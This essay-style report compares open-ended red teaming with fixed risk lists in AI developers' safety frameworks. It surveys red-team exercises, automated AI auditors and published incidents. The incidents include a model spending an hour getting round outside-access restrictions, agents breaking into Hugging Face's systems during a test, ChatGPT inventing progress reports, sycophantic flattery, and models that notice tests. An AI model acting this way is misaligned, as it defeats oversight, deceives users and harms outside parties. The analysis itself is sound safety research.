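Open-ended testing has revealed behaviour that developers had no test for, but most published findings are new routes to familiar harms. None of the best-documented cases uncovered a new domain of catastrophic risk. People had already discussed the risks behind the worst surprises of 2025 and 2026, so a wider search would have helped only if developers had acted on the results.

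### What happens in an open-ended session

A test for a named harm has a set task and a threshold, such as a certain score on hacking exercises. In open-ended red teaming, a tester gets the model and a loose instruction, and nobody knows beforehand what a result will look like. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry guide, recommends red teaming to explore novel risks, which developers can then measure more systematically.

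*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions and can explore the model as they choose. In more structured work, OpenAI specifies the domains, the threat models and the way to present findings.

What testers find also depends on which version of the model they use. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it may be awkward to use and behave differently from the product. Testers can see how the model will behave for users if they wait for the finished product, but the developer then has less time to change it. The interface also affects the results, since an ordinary chat window encourages exploration while a data-labelling form steers testers toward specific tasks.

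Testers usually save the conversation, assign the finding to a category, rate its severity and explain the rating. OpenAI's staff then check whether the behaviour is covered by an existing policy and whether it breaks that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. A tester who has to choose a category may put a strange finding in the nearest one, where it could look ordinary and get lost.

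Few testing sessions are completely open-ended. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, based on the abilities they expect and the problems they already know about, and the outside testers then add more areas.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In 2022, Anthropic ran the largest early exercise with published data, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. They gave the workers a short list of example topics but let them choose any topic and decide for themselves what counted as harmful.

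Before each attack, the worker wrote a sentence describing the plan. The worker then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to catch a bad reply. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4. Workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, or about six minutes or less per conversation.

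The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five, which suggests total pay of roughly $60,000 to $75,000. But about 50 people made 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each on average, so the data is less varied than its size suggests. Some workers saved time by reusing a template. For example, they asked for an insult that started with a certain letter and was aimed at a certain group, then changed the letter and the group.

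Ganguli and colleagues sorted the attacks into categories only afterward. They drew up 20 tags from existing taxonomies, content moderation rules and the 100 most harmful conversations, and reviewers applied up to two tags to each of 1,000 attacks. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. "Other" was also common, which they took as a sign that no fixed set of tags is likely to be comprehensive.

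This is evidence against relying on a list, but only weak evidence that the list missed risks. A reviewer may choose "Other" for something trivial, or for a familiar harm that the tags describe badly. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues mention clusters of attacks that surprised them, including subtle requests for misinformation and attacks about animal abuse, but both harms were already known.

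The workers also missed a risk. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, yet no worker tried to make them write harmful code. A cybersecurity tester working from a list would almost certainly have tried it. The researchers could have suggested it in the instructions, but they kept those loose to encourage creativity.

Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found a successful kind of attack that wasn't in the workers' data: asking the model to play a malevolent character. As with the two teams at the London clinic, each group found things the other missed. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a taxonomy with a free search, which seems right on this evidence.

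### What outsiders found in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which Campos and colleagues recommend as a foundation, used specialists instead of crowdworkers. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's report on the model, describes more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them. Their fields included chemistry, child safety, law and anthropology. OpenAI asked them to explore the model's abilities, assess novel risks and attack the safeguards while its engineers were building them.

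The testers worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten people first tested an early version that could take only one request at a time. Thirty then tested a version with some safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases, the final one on the phone app that customers would use. These figures add up to 170, so some testers may have taken part more than once.

Testing found that GPT-4o, which could talk, on rare occasions answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI already knew from building an earlier voice generator that criminals could use a synthetic voice to impersonate someone, but in these cases nobody had asked for an imitation. OpenAI trained the model to keep to approved voices and added a detector that cuts off the conversation if the voice changes. In the company's own tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation.

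This is probably the clearest published success for open-ended testing, because testers found something odd and the developer built a safeguard and a test for it. The table compares it with earlier findings that Ahmad and colleagues report.

| Model | What testers found | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (images) | Requests for things that look like sexual content could get past the filters | New route to a known harm |
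| GPT-4 (text) | The model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64 | New ability, with no obvious harm of its own |
| DALL-E 3 (images) | Weak defences against misleading images, sexual content and self-harm images | Known harms |
| GPT-4o (voice) | The model sometimes imitated the user's voice without a request | New route to a known harm |

For text and images, OpenAI found no risks in GPT-4o beyond those it had already described for earlier models. Its new findings came from the new part of the product. Ahmad and colleagues likewise consider outside testing most valuable when a model gains much stronger abilities, a new form of interaction or new tools. A developer with a limited budget could therefore concentrate its open-ended testing on what has changed since the last model.

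OpenAI's more recent descriptions of outside testing put less emphasis on unknown risks. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks. OpenAI calls the independent evaluations open-ended, by which it means that outsiders choose their own methods for assessing a particular ability. The abilities tested in GPT-5 included deception, planning laboratory work and hacking, all familiar concerns.

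The same document describes red teaming as a way to stress-test specific safeguards. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had put discovering novel risks first among its purposes. The narrower description may just reflect a change in vocabulary, but it leaves little room for open-ended testing.

### Audits run by AI models

Developers now also use AI models as auditors, which can run far more conversations than people can. In Anthropic's tool *Petri* (2025), one model invents a situation, plays the people in it and simulates the software, while the model being tested responds. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. The audits drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, cooperation with misuse, and whistleblowing, where a model reports its user's apparent wrongdoing to someone else. Anthropic had already used automated auditors for its published reports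 on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In these audits, a researcher's starting instruction mostly determines what the auditor looks for, and the auditor decides how to look. *ANCHOR* (2026), which introduces a rival tool, accordingly describes Petri as testing hypotheses that researchers specify. An audit that starts from a suspicion of deception may find a startling example, but it probably won't find a problem nobody suspected.

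Capable models may also notice that the situation is artificial and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead starts from part of a real coding session and lets the auditor continue it. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits on three models, looking for three kinds of action that go beyond what the user asked for. Each model did worst on a different kind, with GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, most prone to bypassing file permissions.

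As Lim and Neo point out, developers had seen this kind of overreach before the audits, by monitoring how their models behaved in use. Independent researchers have no access to that data, but the audits gave outsiders a way to measure the overreach.

*AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether an auditor can find something unexpected. Its researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had AI investigators look for the behaviours with various tools. How useful the tools were varied greatly with how the model had been trained. Some tools produced accurate clues that the investigators failed to use well. A developer could use this kind of test to choose its auditors, but somebody has already thought of the planted behaviours, and real problems may be harder to recognise.

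*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another approach, in which OpenAI had AI models read real conversations from users whose settings allowed it and report whatever seemed to have gone wrong. The AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then tried to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

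Nobody told the judges which failures to expect. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and then invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, the code it gave a user deleted all their data because ChatGPT hadn't checked what an ambiguous request meant.

Sheahan writes that most of the failures already violated the Model Spec. Of her seven published examples, five violated it, one was borderline, and one probably breached a different policy. But the Model Spec includes rules as broad as being honest, which cover invented progress reports without giving anyone a reason to test for them. Whether a finding counts as new therefore depends on how broadly the developer has written its list. A framework that listed only "harm caused by AI" would cover every domain but wouldn't help the developer decide what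 to test.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, after many users complained.

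OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The use of user ratings resembles the case of the health chatbot whose users gave low ratings to unwelcome advice.

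Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec had a section against it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). But OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. The results of its existing tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good.

OpenAI also had experienced staff spend time with each new model to see how it behaved, which is a modest kind of open-ended search. Some of them said the update felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

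More searching would not necessarily have changed that decision. The testers had noticed something, but the company had no rule requiring it to investigate before release. SaferAI's checklist does include having a rule about acting on red-team findings.

A better search could still have helped. Testers with more time, some of them experts in mental health, might well have produced a conversation in which the model praised a dangerous delusion, which would have been much harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off. But OpenAI says it red-teams frontier models and risky new products, and an update to a year-old model may have counted as neither. A promise to search before releasing each new model would have the same gap unless it also covered updates.

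The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it does not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy every time, their unease about this one was little evidence of a problem. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to add a test for sycophancy.

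### Fourteen months to a standard test

Testers saw the first signs of emotional reliance long before OpenAI had a standard test for it. During early testing of GPT-4o in 2024, some people spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that these cases seemed benign but needed further study, and warned that users might come to need less contact with other people.

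The search found this risk, but the risk was not new. OpenAI had included the risks of treating a model as human among the testers' subjects, and its report cited earlier research on attachment to AI. OpenAI later studied the problem, but in May 2025 it admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for releasing models.

That changed in October 2025, about fourteen months after the GPT-4o report, when OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in spring 2025.

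OpenAI created new test conversations for the October update. On these, the August version of its model behaved acceptably 51% of the time and the October version 98%, according to its published scores. The company chose difficult conversations, so the August figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies were bad. It also wrote both the test and the fix, which makes a large improvement less surprising. Still, OpenAI made quick progress on its own test once it had defined the problem and begun to measure it, which makes the earlier delay look harmful.

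Neither sycophancy nor emotional reliance appears by name on the twelve lists that METR compared. A developer could reasonably reply that its framework is for catastrophes and that neither problem is one. These two cases show that a company can overlook or neglect a harm that affects many people, but not that an equally neglected risk could kill thousands.

### Agents that reached outside systems

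The incidents of 2026 are closer to what frameworks are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and was given, with monitoring, to a limited group inside the company. In one exercise, the model was supposed to share its results only on an internal messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to post their results on a public site, so the model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and posted its results to the site.

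OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the model's work as a whole, since each step can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

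A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, describes this as an attempt to get the answers. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

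Cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list, and loss of control was among its research categories, but the danger at Hugging Face arose in an unusual way. Risk models of cyberattack normally begin with a person who wants to attack someone, as all nine of SaferAI's do. In this case, no person wanted an attack, and the danger came from a test meant to measure risk.

OpenAI could have imagined even this route. The forum post mentions earlier models that had gone online without permission to find useful information. OpenAI had also probably seen its long-running model evade restrictions before the break-in, because by 20 July it had already restored access to that model for several weeks. So part of the problem was again that the company didn't apply what it knew. Participants in an STPA workshop on the testing procedure itself would have asked what might happen if the barriers around a test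 failed, and the workshop would have cost very little.

Ordinary red teaming would probably have missed the behaviour, because a tester who chats with a model for ten minutes can't see what it does after an hour of failed attempts. Long, closely watched sessions with realistic tasks could reveal it, and OpenAI's limited internal use amounted to one. This case is good evidence that watching a model without a fixed list can uncover a serious problem and lead to action.

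OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release models gradually, monitor them and be ready to withdraw them. OpenAI therefore accepts much of SaferAI's argument. But gradual release relies on the first failure being small enough to learn from, and at Hugging Face an outside company bore the consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, thinks gradual release can work if a developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but not if it merely patches each one.

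### Is an open search better than a list?

These cases don't show how much open-ended testing finds, because developers choose what to publish. OpenAI selects the red-team examples in its reports, and its contracts require outside assessors to get its approval before publishing their work. The company says it does this to check accuracy and protect confidential information. Ganguli and colleagues warn that most organisations have strong reasons not to share what their red teams find.

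The bias could run in either direction. A company may prefer to publish a harmless curiosity that it fixed, such as the imitated voice, and withhold a dangerous ability. It also has little reason to report that a team searched for a month and found nothing, so outsiders can't calculate how often a search succeeds.

No published study seems to have given an open-ended search and a list-based search the same budget, which a fair comparison would require. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) compares test questions generated from a detailed taxonomy with questions from an existing collection built without one. The taxonomy produced wider coverage on self-harm, but it also produced about 10,000 questions, compared with 148 in the existing collection. The researchers also measured coverage with the same taxonomy they had used to write the questions, so a risk missing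 from it could not have counted for either side.

*CART* (2026) held the budget fixed and found that an automated search can be more productive when it moves toward a model's observed weaknesses than when it replays a fixed set of attacks. However, the search stayed within given risk categories, so the result supports flexible tactics but is not evidence about whether the categories are complete. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how instructions shape red teaming and compares the instructions for human and automated teams.

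A developer could run the missing experiment by recruiting twenty testers with similar backgrounds, giving ten of them its list of risks, and asking the other ten to look for any risks they can find. After two weeks, judges would rate each finding's severity without knowing which group it came from, and check whether it appeared in a published taxonomy. The developer could also plant a few hidden behaviours, as in *AuditBench*, to see which group noticed them. Serious findings should count for much more than the total number of findings, since an open search may produce many harmless oddities. The testing would take only 40 person-weeks, and the developer could use a model it had already released, so the experiment wouldn't delay a launch.

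## Why do developers keep short lists, and do their reasons hold?

Developers keep their lists short mainly because they reserve their frameworks for a few catastrophes they think they can test for. That is a good reason to have few thresholds, but not to skip looking for other risks. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep a short list and also search for risks beyond it.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest rules for choosing risks. If a risk passes five tests, OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category" and sets thresholds and safeguards for it. Four of the tests closely match the features of a suitable risk listed in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

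| OpenAI's test | What it means | Nearest feature in the Forum's report |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | A credible pathway to extreme harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm | None |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
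| Net new | Nobody could do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | More risk than existing tools already create |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it starts | Sudden or irreversible effects |

A model that could guide someone with basic chemistry training through making a nerve agent would pose a risk that passes all five tests. The path to harm is clear, specialists can write an evaluation for it, and thousands of people could die. The person could not have made the agent with the tools of 2021, and nobody could undo the deaths.

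Suppose a model gradually persuades millions of people to refuse vaccines. Thousands might die in this case too, but over several years, during which health officials could respond, so this risk probably fails the last test.

The Forum's reason for concentrating on sudden or irreversible harm is sensible. A developer may have no time to react to such harm, so it needs safeguards ready beforehand. A slow harm leaves more time, but only if somebody notices it. A company that leaves slow harms off its list therefore has a greater need for a way to watch for them.

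OpenAI classifies some risks that fail a test as "Research Categories". There are five: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop risk models and better tests for them, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework.

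OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the company still linked to the April 2025 version on 1 September, when it classified its newest model in *Path to Astra*.

### Meta and Cohere

Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome and works backward. In the text that METR quoted in December 2025, one such outcome is the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For that outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small cell that can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. It then asks whether its model would uniquely enable someone to execute the scenario.

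The Frontier Model Forum describes a second way to do this, starting with what a model can do and asking how it could lead to harm, and recommends combining the two. An analyst who starts with catastrophes, like an STPA team, is limited to those she has already imagined, but a surprising ability might lead her to a new one. The industry's own advice therefore supports open-ended red teaming. Meta's workshops could also identify new catastrophes if the experts who attend see the model's unexpected results.

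To decide what counts as new, Meta compares its model with everything already available, including other companies' frontier models, while OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. Suppose five companies release models that each make fraud slightly easier. Under Meta's rule, each model might add too little to count, even though together they have made fraud much easier. The Forum calls this "risk creep". OpenAI avoids this problem when choosing which risks to track because its comparison date is fixed.

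*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, says it is generally sensible to ask how much risk a model adds. It also notes that some companies now allow themselves to weaken safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

Cohere filters risks in nearly the opposite way from OpenAI. Its list includes child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, all of which can do serious harm without meeting OpenAI's definition of a catastrophe. Cohere rejects nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because the research is immature. This is more reasonable for Cohere than it would be for OpenAI, whose models are more capable. But weak research can underestimate a danger as easily as exaggerate it, so Cohere has reason to be unsure how large these risks are but not to be confident that they are small.

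### What replaced OpenAI's search for unknown risks

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised a continual process for finding "unknown unknowns". The Preparedness team, which also ran the tests for known risks, had to watch for new categories and make the case for adding them. It was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board, though any of them could change the interval. A team that wanted to change the framework had to supply the proposed wording and the evidence for and against the change. The leaders then decided, and the board could reverse their decision.

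The planned search was fairly modest. OpenAI said it would follow new research and monitor how people misused its models, but it didn't promise that anyone would freely explore a new model before release. SaferAI's graders would probably have wanted more detail about the method and who would carry it out. Still, a team was responsible for the process, and it had a regular deadline.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI says only that it reviews its Tracked Categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", without giving an interval or saying who is responsible. It also describes a general risk assessment that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. OpenAI explains why it moved persuasion and nuclear weapons off the main list, but doesn't mention the search for unknown risks in that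 explanation.

The Research Categories are a partial replacement. OpenAI can use them to list a risk that it takes seriously but can't yet measure, and it publicly promises to study the risks it lists. The 2023 version had neither a place for such risks nor a promise to study them. But someone has to notice a risk before OpenAI can list it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws. In it, OpenAI claims to have "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, then describes them in much the same words as the 2025 assessment. The document covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm. Google DeepMind used similar language in version 3.0 of its framework, which, as quoted by METR, bases thresholds on "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. A company can only set thresholds for risks it can foresee,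 but what it can foresee depends partly on how hard it looks.

Some smaller developers openly treat their lists as incomplete. G42 calls its two entries "an initial list", and Magic writes that there are "at least four" threat models of concern. These phrases don't commit either company to identifying more.

The Frontier Model Forum responds to the criticism that developers' lists are incomplete by pointing out that developers can revise them. It notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all produced second versions of their frameworks, and that such updates may change which risks are covered. It says little about how a developer would learn of a new risk, except that some developers study how people use released models or consult experts from fields outside the current list.

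This advice is hard to reconcile with the Forum's statement elsewhere in its report that the risks most suitable for a framework typically give too little warning before they fully develop. If so, studying how people use a released model would be a poor way to find such risks, because the first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself. Consulting experts before release doesn't have this problem.

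### Does a threshold need a measurable risk?

Developers build their frameworks around if-then promises, which need a clear condition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls thresholds essential because they show when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. If a company promised to stop at a dangerous level of an ability it couldn't measure, nobody could tell whether it had kept the promise.

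Stelling and colleagues criticize companies for defining their risk tolerances with subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable". A developer might fairly reply that it can't make its existing thresholds more precise and also add risks that nobody knows how to measure.

But developers don't apply the standard very strictly to the risks they have chosen. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it would be hard to agree on when a model had reached that level. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold for cyberattack "pretty vague". The Frontier Model Forum includes autonomous behaviour among the agreed domains but concedes that there are no established ways to assess it.

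A company can search for risks without first setting a threshold. A red team can look for a surprising ability before anyone knows how to measure it, and measurement becomes an issue only when the company decides what to do about the result.

The measurability test mostly doesn't exclude the risks that a search would find first, because a risk can pass if OpenAI is able to build a test for it, even if none exists yet. When testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated a user's voice, OpenAI built a detector and measured how well it worked. That finding would have failed the severity test instead, as would most of the published findings from open-ended testing.

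The measurability test is more of a problem when a harm appears only after a model has worked alone for hours, or when the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. For example, OpenAI's list of Research Categories includes long-range autonomy, defined as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. In April 2025, OpenAI kept this off its main list because the risk models were "not yet sufficiently mature". In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is close to what the definition describes.

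OpenAI had listed a possible response to the risk, which was to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model with High capability in a tracked category. But its delay in setting a separate threshold for the risk now looks harmful. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the difficulty is likely to recur because a new kind of risk will usually have an immature risk model.

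A developer could address this with a rule that doesn't depend on measurement. If a search revealed a believable route to severe harm that nobody could yet measure, the company would hold the release until the Safety Advisory Group had made a decision and recorded its reasons. OpenAI already accepts similar rules. It promises to halt development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so.

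Such a rule would need a standard for "believable", or one worried tester could block every release. The first of OpenAI's five tests would be enough. Under it, the tester would have to describe a causal path from the ability to the harm.

### Limited attention

OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is sensible because few biologists can design a good test of whether a model would help someone work with a pathogen, and a framework with thirty risk domains might end up with poor tests for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise defends dividing risks into tiers as a way to direct resources to where they matter most.

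However, a company has to identify risks before it can rank them. Saeri and colleagues also start from the need to prioritise, and their experts put competitive dynamics among the five sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. None of the twelve lists in METR's comparison includes that risk. A developer can't test a model for a race between companies, so it has some excuse for leaving this risk off a list of dangerous capabilities. But the omission shows that a list can be short because the framework is built for only certain kinds of risk, and not only because the listed risks are the worst ones.

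In 2023, OpenAI planned to combine a short list of risk categories with a wide search for unknown risks. It wanted a "relatively compact set" of categories so that it could "go deep" in each, and it intended the search to keep its view broader. Limited attention is a better reason for combining the two than for keeping a short list alone.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a more awkward objection for SaferAI. OpenAI now releases models more often, so it wants automated tests it can run quickly on each one, with occasional deeper studies to check the tests. A month of exploration by a dozen people doesn't fit that schedule. If a company released a new model every six weeks, its search team would be working most of the year, and the searches might become a formality.

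Developers could save thorough searches for models that bring a big change and do something shorter for the rest. They would sometimes misjudge which changes were big, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows. AI auditors could also take over some of the work between thorough searches.

The follow-up work is harder to do with limited resources, because it takes staff away from improving the biology tests. A developer might reasonably limit how many new domains it adds in a year. It would then have to say which findings it had postponed and why, which is the kind of explanation SaferAI is asking for.

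### Can a company search without promising to?

When OpenAI narrowed its list in 2025, its safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal defended the change by saying the framework was for catastrophic risks. "This is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI," she said, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI handles persuasion by banning political campaigning with its products, setting rules in its Model Spec, and investigating misuse. The Frontier Model Forum also says that many developers have wider policies for risks outside their frameworks.

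A company that searches for new risks might have good reason not to promise a particular method. Nobody knows yet which methods work best on AI, so a company that committed to HAZOP workshops could find after a year that they had produced nothing useful.

One reason to promise open-ended risk identification only in general terms is that the developer can then change its methods without breaking the promise. OpenAI did this in 2023. It named a responsible team and a reporting interval but left the method open, so it could have replaced monitoring with red teaming, or red teaming with expert panels.

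A public promise is a weak guarantee, since OpenAI withdrew this one after sixteen months. But outsiders could see the withdrawal, even if they can't tell whether the search has continued.

Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions to OpenAI's 2025 changes. Several experts praised the clearer categories and the stronger emphasis on emerging threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others raised concerns. Both reactions make sense, because OpenAI described several new risks more specifically but gave less detail about how it would find others.

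### Liability and attackers

If a company writes that it left a risk out because it thought the danger minor, and people are then harmed, their lawyers will quote the explanation. Saying nothing gives them less to quote. Some laws also now penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, which is another reason to promise little.

But silence has legal risks too. The same lawyers could argue that a company that never considered an obvious danger was careless. A dated, well-supported explanation might help the company's defence, even if the judgement proved wrong. How a court would weigh these possibilities is uncertain, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise either course.

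Developers might also worry about giving attackers ideas. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results to protect safety or intellectual property. Concern about attackers would be a strong reason to withhold a newly discovered way to make a weapon, but it is a weak reason to withhold a list of excluded risks, because most of those risks are broad and well known. For example, a criminal gains nothing by learning that a company doesn't track unlawful discrimination.

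OpenAI has shown that a company can safely explain why it excluded a risk, even when that risk is nuclear weapons. It says it moved them off the main list because building one requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise, and because nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This explanation wouldn't help anyone build a bomb, but it is specific enough for critics to dispute. They could point out, for example, that secrecy makes the risk harder to measure without reducing it.

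For a new discovery, the company could publish the general domain and withhold the details until it had built safeguards. In the meantime, it could give the full finding to a government body or to other developers. The Forum already describes channels through which developers voluntarily share such information with each other.

### Can anyone plan for an unknown risk?

A company can't design a filter for an unknown misuse or estimate the probability of an unknown accident, so planning for a risk that nobody has thought of may seem pointless. The Forum also warns developers against becoming "overly speculative", and a team told to imagine anything at all could easily produce pages of implausible scenarios.

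MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, answers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) that turning unforeseen risks into foreseen ones is a main function of risk management. Other industries do this when they investigate accidents and near misses. Investigators can start without knowing what they will find, but they need a procedure, access to the evidence and the authority to make changes.

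The analogy is imperfect, since an investigator starts with an event and a search team may have nothing to start from. But developers can start from near misses, such as an agent evading a restriction in a harmless test or a tester feeling that a model is slightly off. A company could require someone to follow up each one and ask what more serious problem it might lead to. This would be easier to organise than a completely open search, and sceptics about speculation should find it easier to accept.

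MIRI also points out that nuclear plants can often recover from several unprecedented failures at once, because their operators understand the underlying mechanisms deeply and have redundant protections. AI developers don't understand their models nearly as well, so they can't copy the whole approach. But gradual release, the ability to withdraw a model, and protection against theft all work even when no one knows which danger will appear.

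If a company could reliably withdraw any model within an hour of the first sign of trouble, it would have less need to search for risks before release. But withdrawal doesn't help with harms that are complete by the time anyone notices, or with a model whose files the company has published for anyone to download. The case for searching before release is therefore strongest for developers who publish their models and for sudden, permanent harms, which are the kind developers say their frameworks are for.

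### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technology, makes a different criticism of the lists. He is less concerned with undiscovered risks than with known risks that no company properly takes responsibility for, which he calls orphan risks. Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Because the documents are dated and archived, he could follow how each company's choice of risks changed.

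Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 list included it, with a scale that ran from models as persuasive as a poor article to models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The company removed it in April 2025. In May 2026 it brought much of the subject back, as "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime, and he attributes the return to regulators' influence over the list.

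He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses for itself and those regulators choose for it. Both companies and regulators include sudden, quantifiable risks. Risks that are harder to handle, such as manipulation, appear where the law requires them but are missing from most of the frameworks companies wrote for themselves. Google DeepMind is an exception because its own framework includes manipulation.

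Maynard identifies four filters that a risk must pass to be included in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI states the first two among its five tests. The other two are harder to establish from published documents. A company that left out a risk because managing it would slow a product would be unlikely to say so in its framework, and the same omission could have an innocent explanation. As a remedy, Maynard proposes defining risk as a threat to something people value, which would bring in harms that are never counted in deaths or dollars.

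Maynard spent two days producing an earlier version of the paper with Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and commented on several drafts. He thought the result fell short of his standard, so he spent three more days rewriting it without the model. Anthropic is one of the four companies the paper examines, and some choices from the earlier version may remain. The persuasion example doesn't depend on how the paper was written, because anyone can check it against OpenAI's documents.

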